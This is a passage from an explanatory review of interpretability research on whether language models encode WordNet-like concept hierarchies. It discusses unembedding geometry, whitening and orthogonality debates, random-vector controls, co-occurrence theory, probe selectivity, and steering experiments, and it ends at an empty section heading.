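
Different networks may be coming to represent the world in a common way, as the Platonic representation hypothesis holds, without representing it as people do. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compares the properties that people and language models list for abstract concepts. The models list more verbal associations than people do and fewer internal states and emotions. Models from different companies also resembled one another much more than they resembled people. This counts against the idea that models must converge on human concepts if they converge with one another, at least for abstract words. It doesn't establish that the models found real divisions in the world that people had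 missed, since they also learned from much the same text and have no feelings or bodily sensations to report.

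## Whether WordNet's hierarchy is in the geometry of word vectors

If a language model arranges words as WordNet does, its unembedding vectors for "dog", "owl" and "trout" should share something that the vector for "oak" lacks, and the vectors for "dog" and "horse" should also share something that those for "owl" and "trout" lack. Since 2024, researchers have argued about whether the vectors show this, whether an invented hierarchy would fit them equally well, and where the pattern comes from.

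### From token vectors to concept vectors

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* that WordNet's hierarchy is in the geometry of word vectors. They worked mainly with Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter model. Its vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, each with an unembedding vector of 2,048 numbers.

They first had to decide how to measure angles. A model's output depends only on the products u_t·h. One could multiply every u_t by an invertible matrix A, and every h by the inverse of A's transpose, without changing any of these products. The angles between the unembedding vectors would change, though, so the raw angles are partly an accident of training. Park and colleagues deal with this by whitening the vectors:

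g(t) = C^(−1/2) (u_t − ū)

Here ū is the average of the unembedding vectors and C is their covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. The whitened vectors are centred on zero and have the same spread in every direction. Park and colleagues use whitening to estimate the geometry in which concepts that can vary independently, such as a vehicle's colour and its type, are at right angles.

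Next they define a vector for a whole category w, such as "animal". They collect the tokens that fall under w in WordNet and compute the average m of their whitened vectors and the covariance S of those vectors. The concept vector is then

ℓ_w = (v·m) v, where v is S⁺m scaled to length 1

and S⁺ is a kind of inverse of S. The direction v is one on which the category's words score high and vary little. The length of ℓ_w is the average of those scores. When the words vary equally in all directions, ℓ_w is simply their average, m.

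The main theorem concerns a category z that falls under w, as mammal falls under animal:

ℓ_w · (ℓ_z − ℓ_w) = 0

The vector for a parent concept, such as ℓ_animal, is at right angles to the difference between child and parent, such as ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal. Adding ℓ_animal to an activation should raise the score of every animal word by the same amount, which leaves the odds between mammals and other animals unchanged. Adding ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal should change those odds without affecting words for plants or furniture. These changes are independent, so if independent changes are at right angles, the two vectors must be too. The mammal vector is then the animal vector plus a perpendicular refinement, and the carnivore vector adds another refinement to that.

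The theorem assumes that concept vectors with these properties exist. Whether they do in a real model is a matter for experiment.

### The test on WordNet

Park and colleagues took 593 noun synsets and 364 verb synsets from WordNet. They merged each parent that had only one child with that child, and kept only one parent for any synset that had several.

They estimated each concept vector from 70% of the category's words and tested it on the other 30%. The held-out words scored close to the value the theory predicts, and random words scored close to zero. Related categories also had similar vectors. The vectors for mammal and bird, for example, overlap because both contain the animal component. Across the hierarchy, the parent vector was nearly at a right angle to the child vector minus the parent vector, as the theorem requires. Results were similar for verbs, and for nouns in Llama 3, an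 open model from Meta.

They also added the difference between two concept vectors to the final activation and measured how the output changed. The table gives the average change in the log-odds between words of two categories, first for the pair used to build the vector and then for a pair whose log-odds should not change.

| Vector added | Change for that pair | Pair that should not change | Its change |
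|---|---|---|---|
| plant → animal | 5.13 | mammal → reptile | −0.06 |
| fluid → solid | 9.83 | crystal → food | 0.38 |
| scientist → contestant | 14.42 | athlete → player | −0.15 |

A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word over a plant word by about 170. The averages in the last column are near zero, but the individual values vary somewhat. For mammal and reptile, the standard deviation is 1.22, and a shift of that size changes the odds between two particular words by a factor of more than three.

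This is a weak test of whether the model uses the directions. The output scores are linear in the final activation, so adding a vector shifts the difference between any two words' scores by the dot product of that vector with the difference between their whitened vectors, whatever text the model has read. Park and colleagues could therefore compute the shift from the vectors alone. The test confirms that the directions are suited to controlling the output, but doesn't show that earlier layers rely on "animal" to produce it.

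WordNet's categories under "animal" include "chordate" and "aquatic vertebrate", which made it hard to collect tokens for everyday groups such as fish and insects. For their pictures of the geometry of animals, Park and colleagues instead had ChatGPT produce the word lists and checked them by hand. So the pictures show how the model they studied arranges a familiar classification of animals, which differs slightly from WordNet's.

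### Bleggs, rubes and random vectors

Other researchers soon reran the published code on categories they thought should fail. These included emotions, where joy and sadness ought to point in opposite directions, and five nonsense categories, each a list of around a hundred unrelated objects. They also ran the code on a matrix of random, untrained unembedding vectors. In their plots, all of these showed much the same right angles as the animals.

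The critics blamed whitening and the number of dimensions. When a space has at least as many dimensions as there are tokens, whitening can put all the token vectors at right angles to one another. Any hierarchy one cares to invent will then satisfy the theorem. Their example has six tokens, with vectors a to f of length 1, all perpendicular. Suppose that a, b and c are "bleggs" and the rest are "rubes", and that a is the only member of a narrower kind of blegg called a "lant". Under Park and colleagues' definition, the concept vectors are averages:

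ℓ_blegg = (a + b + c)/3 and ℓ_lant = a

The product of ℓ_blegg with a is 1/3. The product of ℓ_blegg with itself is 3/9, which is also 1/3. So

ℓ_blegg · (ℓ_lant − ℓ_blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

and the theorem holds for a hierarchy that means nothing. The critics' write-up used the plain sum a + b + c for the parent, which gives 1 − 3 = −2. That is a slip in the example, and with the correct length their argument goes through.

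Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all its vectors exactly perpendicular. But the cosine between two random vectors in n dimensions is typically about 1/√n in size, which is about 0.02 for 2,048 dimensions. Made-up categories should therefore satisfy the theorem nearly as well as they do in the toy case.

The critics raised a similar objection to the claim that sibling categories form a simplex, the general version of a triangle or tetrahedron. Any three points that don't lie on a line form a triangle, and a handful of random points in 2,048 dimensions will almost always form a simplex. Another researcher repeated the test with random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary and also got simplices, although the random categories were closer to the centre than the animal ones.

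One of the paper's authors disputed the emotion result because the critics had plotted joy words in the plane of "sadness" and "emotion" without estimating a vector for joy. With the critics' own word lists, the cosine between the joy and sadness vectors was 0.22, and the cosine between sadness and sadness-minus-joy was 0.68. The second cosine is far from zero, the value for a right angle, so joy doesn't appear as a parent or child of sadness. The first is slightly positive, which makes sense if both vectors contain a component for emotion, but it suggests that making a text more joyful may not make it less sad.

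*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) provides separate evidence that small departures from right angles carry information. It compares the angles between directions for 28 semantic features with survey data on how people rate words. The cosine between two directions correlated at 0.76 with how closely people's ratings on the two features were related. A method that pushes vectors towards right angles risks removing some of this information.

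### Which results survive the controls

The same author agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines. Park and colleagues released the first version of the paper in June 2024, added a fuller set of controls in the second version that October, and kept them in the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025.

The most useful control shuffles the vectors so that each token gets another token's vector, while each category keeps the same words. "Mammal" is still a subset of "animal", but the vectors no longer relate to the words' meanings.

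| Test | Gemma's own vectors | Shuffled vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Score of held-out words on their category's vector | near the predicted value | near zero |
| Similarity of sibling categories | clearly positive | near zero |
| Cosine of parent with child-minus-parent, all words | near zero | near zero |
| The same cosine, independent 70% samples | near zero | about −0.2 |

The third row supports the critics' main point. When all the words are included in the estimate, the right angles appear even for meaningless vectors, because the child's words are a subset of the parent's. An appendix to the paper derives this for random vectors by the same reasoning as in the blegg example. Right angles estimated this way are therefore not evidence that a model has learned a hierarchy.

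Park and colleagues also replaced each true parent with a randomly chosen category. The cosine then moved far from zero, which they took to show that the right angles aren't a by-product of high dimensions. But the same thing happens in the invented hierarchy. If the lants get "rube" as a false parent, with vector (d + e + f)/3, the dot product of that vector with child-minus-parent is 0 − 1/3, and the cosine is −0.5. Subtracting an unrelated vector leaves a difference that points partly away from it, whether or not the categories mean anything.

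The last row is more informative because Park and colleagues drew a separate 70% sample of words for every synset, so the child's sample was no longer contained in the parent's. The right angles remained with Gemma's real vectors but not with the shuffled ones.

To see why, suppose a parent has 100 words, a child has 50 of them, and all the vectors are perpendicular with length 1, as in the blegg example. The samples contain 70 and 35 words and share 24.5 on average. The dot product of the two averages is 24.5/(70 × 35) = 0.010, while the parent average's dot product with itself is 1/70 = 0.014. These no longer cancel, so the cosine is −0.24, close to what Park and colleagues found. The real vectors can avoid this only if the words in a category have enough in common that any large sample of animal words, for example, gives nearly the same average.

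The held-out words are also more direct evidence that WordNet's categories can be decoded from the unembedding vectors, because a vector estimated from 70 random objects would not be expected to pick out the other 30. Categories that are close in the hierarchy also have similar vectors. The right angles are weaker evidence than they first seemed, and they depend on the choice of geometry, since Park and colleagues found that they disappear without whitening.

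### When the categories appear in training

The critics' untrained vectors raise the question of what training adds. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tracked unembedding vectors through the training of Pythia, a family of open models with public training snapshots. They trained a probe for each of 35 of WordNet's broadest word categories, such as nouns for animals, using two-thirds of the whole-word tokens, and tested it on the rest.

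In the version with 160 million parameters, median accuracy rose from 0.499 before training, where chance is 0.5, to 0.874 by the end. All 35 categories were decodable by step 1,000, within the first 1% of training, and 33 made their largest gain between steps 128 and 1,000. In a model with a billion parameters, the median category became decodable at step 512.

Word categories differ in ways that have little to do with meaning, such as how common or how long their words are. He and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on these kinds of properties alone. It did well on some categories early on, but from step 512 the vectors had higher median accuracy. They also compared each category with random sets of tokens matched on the same properties, and with shuffled labels. By step 1,000 all 35 categories scored higher than both controls. Keeping variants such as "dog" and "Dog" on the same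 side of the split lowered the final median only slightly, to 0.841.

So untrained vectors may show right angles, but they don't contain WordNet's categories. He and colleagues tested broad groups side by side and did not look at how categories nest inside one another. The timing they found agrees with *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025), which compared distances between word vectors in Pythia-12B and another open model, OLMo-7B, with annotated features of the words.

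The structure's appearance so early in training suggests a simple source. He and colleagues note that language models first learn how common each word is, then roughly which word tends to follow which, and only later make richer predictions. Much of the WordNet structure in the vectors might therefore come from counts of which words appear together.

### A hierarchy from word counts

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, worked out what such counts would produce. For two words i and j, they measure

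M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j))

P_ij is the probability of finding the two words within a window of 16 words, with closer pairs counting more. P_i and P_j are the frequencies of the individual words. M is zero if the words appear together as often as expected by chance, positive if they do so more often, and never above 2.

In English Wikipedia, the average of M falls steadily as the WordNet distance between the words grows. Distance here means the number of is-a links from one word to the other, in a simplified hierarchy that gives each word a single parent. A good fit is

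f(d) = 1.967 e^(−1.235d)

so each extra link cuts the average to about 29% of its previous value.

Word2vec, an older method, produces word vectors whose dot products approximate M, so the main axes of these vectors are the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a list of scores, one for each word. Multiplying M by this list gives the same list scaled by a constant, called the eigenvalue. Words spread out further along axes with larger eigenvalues.

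Nava and Wyart prove two theorems about this for a symmetric tree in which every word above the bottom level has two children and M depends only on distance. The first shows that the axes can be chosen so that each one either gives the same score to all words at the same depth or splits the words below a single node, giving opposite scores to words in mirrored positions on its two branches. The second shows that if f is also positive and decreasing, the axis with the largest eigenvalue gives every word a positive score. The main split below a higher node then has an eigenvalue at least as large as the main split below a lower one, so broad divisions come before fine ones.

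A tree with seven words shows how this works. Organism divides into plant and animal, plant into flower and tree, and animal into bird and fish. The fitted curve gives these values:

f(0) = 1.967, f(1) = 0.572, f(2) = 0.166, f(3) = 0.048, f(4) = 0.014

The eigenvector that splits flower from tree gives flower a score of 1, tree −1 and every other word 0. Multiplying by M turns flower's score into f(0) − f(2) = 1.80 and tree's into −1.80. Every other word is equally far from both, so its score stays at 0. The eigenvalue is therefore 1.80, and the split between bird and fish has the same eigenvalue.

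To split plants from animals, give plant a score of p, flower and tree a score of q each, the animal side the opposite scores, and organism 0. Multiplying by M gives

plant: (f(0) − f(2))p + 2(f(1) − f(3))q = 1.80p + 1.05q

flower: (f(1) − f(3))p + (f(0) + f(2) − 2f(4))q = 0.52p + 2.11q

With p = 1 and q = 0.87, both scores grow by the same factor, about 2.71. This is more than 1.80 because plant, flower and tree reinforce one another. Only the axis on which all seven words have positive scores has a larger eigenvalue, about 3.47. So if we kept only two axes for these words, the second would separate plants from animals, but neither would separate flowers from trees.

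### Tests on word2vec and Gemma

Nava and Wyart tested the prediction on 15-word trees drawn from WordNet, using up to 5,000 trees for each possible root word. For each tree, they compared the leading axes predicted by the fitted curve with those of the actual vectors. Their score is 1 when the top k axes span the same space in both, and it averages k/15 when the axes are chosen at random.

Both the word2vec vectors and Gemma's unembedding vectors scored well above shuffled labels. They also beat a stricter control that kept the same 15 vectors but moved them to random positions in the tree. Only 21 words could serve as the root of a 15-word tree, but 144 could serve as the root of a seven-word tree, and the result held for most of those. It also held without whitening, whereas Park and colleagues' right angles did not.

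To re-examine those right angles, Nava and Wyart built artificial vectors from only the fitted curve and WordNet distances, then applied Park and colleagues' estimator, including the independent 70% samples. The cosines were again near zero for true parents and well away from zero for random ones. The cosines for true parents weren't exactly zero even though the artificial vectors contained no noise, which suggests that the underlying pattern isn't one of perfect right angles. So a model can pass even the version of the test that survives shuffling without any special mechanism for hierarchies.

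The artificial vectors were made using WordNet distances, so they are not a control in the way that shuffled vectors are. The experiment shows that a hierarchy in the word counts is enough to produce one in the vectors, and the Wikipedia measurements show that the word counts do contain a hierarchy, at least on average.

The theorems apply to word2vec, and nobody has extended them to the full training of a large language model. Related theory makes it plausible that similar results hold there. According to *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025), training to predict the next word also draws on a table of how often each word follows each context. The main axes of that table carry a lot of information about meaning too.

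### Whether a statistical origin makes the joints less real

Nava and Wyart conclude that the arrangement may be useful to a model but did not arise because it was useful. The arrangement could still reflect real categories, even if the model learned it only from which words occur together. On Wentworth's account of natural abstractions, a good category is a summary of what different observations have in common, so he would expect a statistical origin. Plants and animals also differ in ways that have nothing to do with language, which is partly why people write about them in different contexts.

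The result fits the view that models learn human categories by imitation at least as well as the view that any intelligent system would find them. WordNet's builders drew on English usage, and Gemma learned from mostly English text. If WordNet and Gemma both inherited their categories from the way people write, they would agree even where those categories are arbitrary. The geometry doesn't show whether people found a division in the world or made it up and then wrote about it consistently.

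Word counts also reflect structure other than WordNet's. Nava and Wyart describe related work in which the months of the year form a circle and cities form a rough map, because neighbouring months and nearby cities appear together more often. Several systems of categories are therefore visible in the same vectors, which is roughly what someone who thinks no division is privileged would predict. The controls so far have compared WordNet with shuffled or random groupings. Comparing it with a sensible rival, such as a cook's classification of plants and animals, would be a better test of whether WordNet's divisions are special.

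A more serious gap is that the counts are symmetric (M_ij = M_ji), while the is-a relation has a direction. The counts record that "dog" and "mammal" are close, but not that dogs are mammals and most mammals aren't dogs. Without that direction, an ontology only shows which topics are related.

*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) looks for the direction of inclusion in mathematics, where definitions settle which structures include which. For example, every monoid is a semigroup, but not the reverse. Gangloff built a vector for each of 97 structures by averaging a model's activations over texts about it and subtracting the average for all concepts. He then measured each score relative to the vector's score on texts about its own structure. If the vectors captured inclusion, texts about monoids should score higher on the semigroup vector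 than texts about semigroups do on the monoid vector.

Across 520 such pairs and four models, the vectors gave the correct direction 54–59% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Scores did fall as structures became less closely related, so the vectors reflected distance. But simple word statistics from the same texts did so equally well, and the pattern disappeared once Gangloff subtracted what those statistics explained. Park and colleagues' estimator gave the same results and did not produce their right angles.

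These vectors came from hidden layers and from whole texts, so they don't contradict the results for Gemma's unembedding vectors. The direction was still present in the models, since a probe trained on statements such as "x is a group" could tell true statements from near misses with high accuracy, even for structures it had not seen in training. Gangloff traces the failure to which texts were averaged, where in them the activations were read, and what was subtracted. He found another averaged vector that separated members of a structure from non-members fairly well by using questions such as "Is x a group?", reading the activations at the name of x, and subtracting the average for objects that don't belong. A researcher who relied only on the usual kind of averaged vector might wrongly conclude that the model had learned which concepts are related but not how.

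### Single words and the last layer

All the positive results for WordNet's hierarchy concern words that are single tokens. Nava and Wyart kept 11,735 of these after requiring a match in Gemma's vocabulary and removing ambiguous cases. WordNet 3.0 has about 82,000 noun synsets, so most of it was not tested. The remaining words also tend to be common ones, whose vectors have had the most training. A category such as "placental mammal" can still have a concept vector, but only through the single-token words below it, and categories with too few of those words are left out.

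Each token also has just one unembedding vector, however many meanings it has. WordNet puts the leaf of a plant and the leaf of a table in different branches, but the model uses the same vector to predict either. Only context distinguishes the two meanings, and the unembedding vectors contain no context.

These results also describe only the last step of the computation. Park and colleagues say their whitening method works only there, and they leave the geometry of the inner layers as an open problem. Nava and Wyart examined activations from the middle layers of Gemma and a small Llama model and found a much weaker match with the predicted hierarchy. A model could organize its output vocabulary much as WordNet does and still use quite different categories in its inner layers.

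## Whether models use the categories that probes can read

A probe may be able to read a category from a model's activations even if that category plays no part in the model's output. The probe may also have learned much of the classification itself, and a control that is easy to run helps show how much. To find out whether the model uses the category, researchers have to intervene on the model and see whether its output changes.

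### Control tasks

The standard control comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They worked with ELMo, an early language model, and with part-of-speech tagging, in which every word in a sentence gets one of 45 tags, such as singular noun. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can get these tags right only by memorising which tag goes with which word. The measure they proposed is

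selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes perform similarly well on the real tags, but the large network also gets 92.8% of the random tags right, so its accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), possibly because individual words are easier to identify in the first.

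WordNet categories are especially prone to this problem because a word's place in WordNet, like its random tag, depends almost entirely on the word itself. The simplest protection is to test the probe on words it never saw in training, where memorised answers don't help. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes an early example. In 2020, Ravichander and colleagues trained a probe on representations of word pairs from the language model BERT to tell whether one word was a broader term for the other. Accuracy was above 0.90 when only the broader word was new to the probe, but below 0.60, close to chance, when both words were new.

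*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that accuracy on random tags measures only the probe's own learning. Its probe, which works by prompting the model, got 74% of random tags right, although other tests suggested that the probe could learn very little by itself. If the activations identify each word, they already contain most of what is needed to look up its tag.

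Researchers still use selectivity, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents it as the check on a probe's accuracy. They now adapt the random labels to the shortcut they are concerned about. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns random labels by position in a chain of reasoning, because its probes might succeed just by detecting an activation's position in the chain. But even a perfectly selective probe may read information that the model doesn't use.

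### A map from child to parent

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether models use whole hierarchies, in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. They studied inner layers, which the work on unembedding vectors leaves out, and names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth". They used five trees, covering locations, persons, organisations, organisms and research topics. The location tree has part-of links, such as those from Tokyo to Japan to Eastern Asia, and the links in the other trees are closer to is-a. They kept only the links that a model got right in a multiple-choice quiz, so their results are about how models store the links they have learned rather than how many they have learned.

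Let s be the activation at the last token of a child, such as "Tokyo", and let o be the average activation over the tokens of its parent, "Japan", at a later layer. They approximate the step from one to the other by

o ≈ Ws + b

An ordinary probe would fit W to labels. Sakata and colleagues instead measure how o responds to small changes in s and average the result over eight examples, which makes W a linear summary of the model's own computation between the two layers. Running the map backwards gives each parent category c a direction among the child activations:

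v_c = the average of W⁺(o − b) over examples whose parent is c, scaled to length 1

Here W⁺ is a kind of inverse of W that keeps only its strongest dimensions, 160 out of 4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B. The predicted parent of a child is the category c with the highest v_c·s.

They held out whole subtrees for testing. For locations, they fitted the map on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested it on Asia and Africa, so it could not have memorised the test places. A vector for Japan still requires some examples of places in Japan, so only the map generalises to new continents.

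To test use, they took prompts such as "Paris is part of" and changed the activation at the last token of "Paris" in every layer:

h → h + β‖h‖(v_Germany − v_France)

where β is about 0.1. The edit counted as a success if the model then gave Germany a higher probability than France. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B over the five domains:

| Source of the directions | Accuracy | Steering success |
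|---|---|---|
| Average activation of each parent's children | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Linear classifier | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Child-to-parent map | 0.75 | 0.56 |

The classifier can't predict categories it has never seen, so its training had to include part of the test data, which gave it an advantage. Across four models from the Llama and Qwen families, the map still had the highest accuracy in all 20 combinations of model and domain and the best steering in 18.

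Sakata and colleagues also gave every test child a wrong parent from the same level of its tree. Accuracy fell from 0.74–0.84 to 0.007–0.018, which shows the method does more than tell lower levels from higher ones. But this is not a control task in Hewitt and Liang's sense, because they did not refit the map to the wrong parents. A low score was also nearly guaranteed, since a method that picks the right parent for 75% of children can match the wrong parents for at most 25%. A more informative control replaced the steering vectors with random ones of the same length. Steering success on Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 0.56 to 0.0014, so the edit's direction matters, not just its size.

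The steering was not very precise. When the researchers applied an edit to inputs from a third category, which it should have left alone, 21% of correct answers became wrong. The standard for success was also fairly generous, because Germany had to rank above only France, not every other option. In a related test where the new parent shared all its higher ancestors with the old one, the intended parent ranked first among all the options in 31% of cases, up from 1% without the edit.

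### When a readable category doesn't steer

The averages hide large differences between domains and models. The next table uses only examples that all four models answered correctly.

| Domain | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B: steering | Qwen3 14B: accuracy | Qwen3 14B: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Research topics | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
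| Persons | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Organisations | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Organisms | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

For organisms, Qwen3 14B has the higher accuracy but much lower steering success. Other results in the same paper cast doubt on whether this means the model stores the classification of living things without using it.

In a smaller set of edits to Qwen3 14B, moving an animal to another order within the same class, such as from one group of mammals to another, worked 82% of the time, but moving it to an order in a different class worked only 2% of the time. After the moves to a different class, the model's answer about the animal's class still changed as intended in 80% of cases. These edits seem to have moved the animal out of its original class without putting it in the right order of the new one, for example out of the mammals but not into the right group of birds.

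Steering success also depends on the prompt format. The main experiments used multiple-choice questions. With plain sentences of the form "X is a Y", steering success for organisms rose from 0.57 to 0.80 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.41 to 0.63 in Qwen3 8B. In Qwen3 14B, success with the simple method of averaging the activations of a category's children rose from 0.15 to 0.54. The low scores in the main experiments therefore partly reflect how hard it is to override a multiple-choice answer.

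The researcher may also have found a direction that works well for reading a category but poorly for changing it. Suppose one coordinate of the activation, x, contains an animal signal plus noise, and another coordinate, y, contains only the same noise. The best detector is x − y, because the noise cancels. But texts about animals differ from other texts only in x, so pushing the activation along x − y also lowers y, which has nothing to do with animals. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports this kind of difference for truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction differed from the best probe and lay closer to the difference between the two groups' averages. Sakata and colleagues' results for Qwen3 14B fit this pattern, since the linear classifier was more accurate than the averages but steered worse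 in all five domains. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, the classifier was better at both.

A failed intervention is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one. Still, some readable features probably have no effect on the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranked the units of a sparse autoencoder by their weight in a probe and, separately, by their influence on the model's output. Many of the units that the probe relied on had little influence on the output, though a smaller set mattered for both. Anyone who uses a probe as a monitor needs to know whether the features it reads affect the model's behaviour.

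Steering success also depends on which layers researchers edit. In Llama 3.1 8B, editing only layers 1–10 at the child's last token gave a steering success of 0.40, while editing only layers 12–21 gave 0.04. By those later layers, the model may already have passed the relevant information to later tokens. Training models to follow instructions also slightly widened the gap between accuracy and steering success. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.71 and steering success fell from 0.50 to 0.43.

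### One tree or several

An ontology's links must be consistent with one another. If a dolphin belongs to Cetacea, the order of whales and dolphins, and Cetacea are mammals, then a dolphin is a mammal. Sakata and colleagues' method predicts each level separately, and for Llama 3.1 8B it correctly placed the dolphin in Cetacea but classified it as a fish rather than a mammal at the next level up. It also assigned Leping, a Chinese city, to India while correctly placing it in Eastern Asia, which does not include India. The researchers had kept only links that the model answered correctly, so these mistakes probably come more from the linear readout than from the model's knowledge. They still show that a set of accurate probes is not an ontology, because nothing makes the probes' answers consistent.

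A stronger test of consistency is to change one link in the hierarchy and check whether the levels above it change too. Sakata and colleagues edited the activation for Tiberias to move it from Israel to Morocco, changing only the country. The model then ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia as its region and Africa above Asia as its continent. Across all such moves between continents in Llama 3.1 8B, the new country ranked above the original in 30% of cases, the new region in 56% and the new continent in 63%. When the new country was in the same region as the old one, the region and the continent each stayed correct in 85% of cases.

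These figures make it unlikely that the model derives the continent from the country. In at least a third of the moves between continents, the continent changed although the country did not. A simpler explanation is that the vector for Morocco includes a component shared by African places, so adding it shifts all the levels at once, and the broad ones most easily. That resembles Park and colleagues' account of the unembedding vectors, in which a child category's vector is its parent's vector plus a refinement.

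WordNet puts all its nouns in a single tree under "entity" and links them with the same is-a pointer throughout. To see whether models have anything similar, Sakata and colleagues compared maps of different scope on Llama 3.1 8B. A single map for everything had an accuracy of 0.66 and a steering success of 0.36. Separate maps for each domain raised these to 0.72 and 0.51, and separate maps for each level of each domain raised them to 0.75 and 0.56. Maps fitted on one domain often remained fairly accurate on another, but steering with them worked much less often, and for some pairs of domains almost never.

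So these models don't seem to have one general "parent of" operation that works equally well for physicists, dolphins and cities, at least not a linear one. The directions that affect answers lie in different subspaces for different domains. This counts against a universal tree that relies on one mechanism, though a model could still store the branches of one tree in different places. The experiment could not show whether the five trees join higher up, because they had separate roots and left out the upper-level categories, such as object, that could connect them.

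The subspaces may nonetheless have similar internal layouts. Sakata and colleagues compared the shapes formed by the category vectors in each domain by measuring how the points join into clusters and loops as balls drawn around them grow. The average distance between two hierarchical domains was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and a comparison set of random vectors or ordinary nouns. Some of that similarity could come from the processing, because all the category vectors had been through an inverse map, while the nouns' activations came straight from the model.

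### Is-a links and other relations

If models organise words as WordNet does, the is-a relation should stand out from weaker kinds of relatedness. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, tested this on Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They drew 1,000 word pairs from WordNet for each of four relations: synonyms, antonyms, broader terms and narrower terms. They added 1,000 unrelated pairs and put every pair into neutral sentences such as "Consider A and B together". They then trained a linear probe to classify the relation, with no word appearing in both the training and test sets.

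Cao and colleagues studied six relations, including part and whole, in Llama 3.1 8B and three other models. They took nouns from different sentences, so that a probe could not rely on how the two words appeared together. Their probe scores each relation r as

z_r = aᵀW_r b

where a and b are the activations for the two words and W_r is a matrix learned for that relation. They subtract the score of the same kind of probe trained on random vectors. A separate direction score counts a pair only if the probe is right in both orders, for example calling animal broader than robin and robin narrower than animal. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, with Diera and Scherp's figures taken from the best layer.

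| Relation | Diera and Scherp: accuracy | Cao and colleagues: score above control | Cao and colleagues: direction above control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broader term | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Narrower term | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Whole | not tested | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Part | not tested | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Synonym | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Antonym | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The two studies' results differ most for antonyms. Cao and colleagues used only nouns, which have few antonyms, whereas Diera and Scherp included adjectives and verbs. WordNet has no is-a links between adjectives, so a probe that recognised an adjective could rule out two of the four relations. Prefixes such as "un-" may also have helped the probe identify antonyms.

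Probes do not consistently detect is-a links better than other relations. Diera and Scherp's probe recognised broader terms about as well as synonyms, and Cao and colleagues' probe detected part-whole links about as well as is-a links. Is-a links did stand out on direction, scoring more than twice as high as part-whole links, though still low. Cao and colleagues also trained their probe on direct links alone and tested it on indirect ones, such as robin to animal via bird. For Llama, the score fell with distance but stayed above the control for links of up to eight steps. At nine steps, the score for broader terms was no longer above the control.

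Diera and Scherp tested direction by reversing the words in each pair and swapping the labels. Accuracy on Llama fell from 0.88 to 0.81 for pairs originally labelled as broader-term, but from 0.89 to 0.65 for pairs originally labelled as narrower-term. They conclude that models represent the link from a narrower term to a broader one more robustly. But a reversed narrower-term pair is just another broader-term pair, so the difference may have come from bias in the probe or from the particular words in each set.

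They also intervened on a sparse autoencoder's units. For each relation, they selected the units with the largest probe weights (256 of 32,768 for Llama) and either added them to unrelated pairs or removed them from related ones.

| Relation (Llama 3.1 8B) | Net share switched to the relation by adding units | Share that lost the relation after removing units |
|---|---|---|
| Broader term | 0.69 | 0.35 |
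| Narrower term | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Synonym | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Antonym | 0.79 | 0.62 |

Effects in GPT-2 were close to zero, and those in Pythia were small and unstable. Randomly chosen units had less than a tenth of the effect. Diera and Scherp acknowledge that these figures measure changes in the probe's predictions, not the model's output. They chose the units for their influence on the probe, so changing them unsurprisingly changed its predictions. The experiment shows that a small set of units can carry the information, but not whether Llama uses them.

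Part-whole links, like Sakata and colleagues' trees, are specific to a domain. In *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*, Proietti and Lenci (2025) looked in Llama 2 for a direction that leads from wholes to parts, such as from car to wheel, and found one each for vehicles, mammals, buildings and birds. On average, pairs scored between 32 and 44 on the direction for their own class but between −2 and 9 on the others. A single direction for all part-whole pairs fitted much less well. The model also assigned a higher probability to sentences like "The wheel is a part of the car" than to the reverse for only about three-quarters of the part-whole pairs.

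### Reasoning from a category to its members

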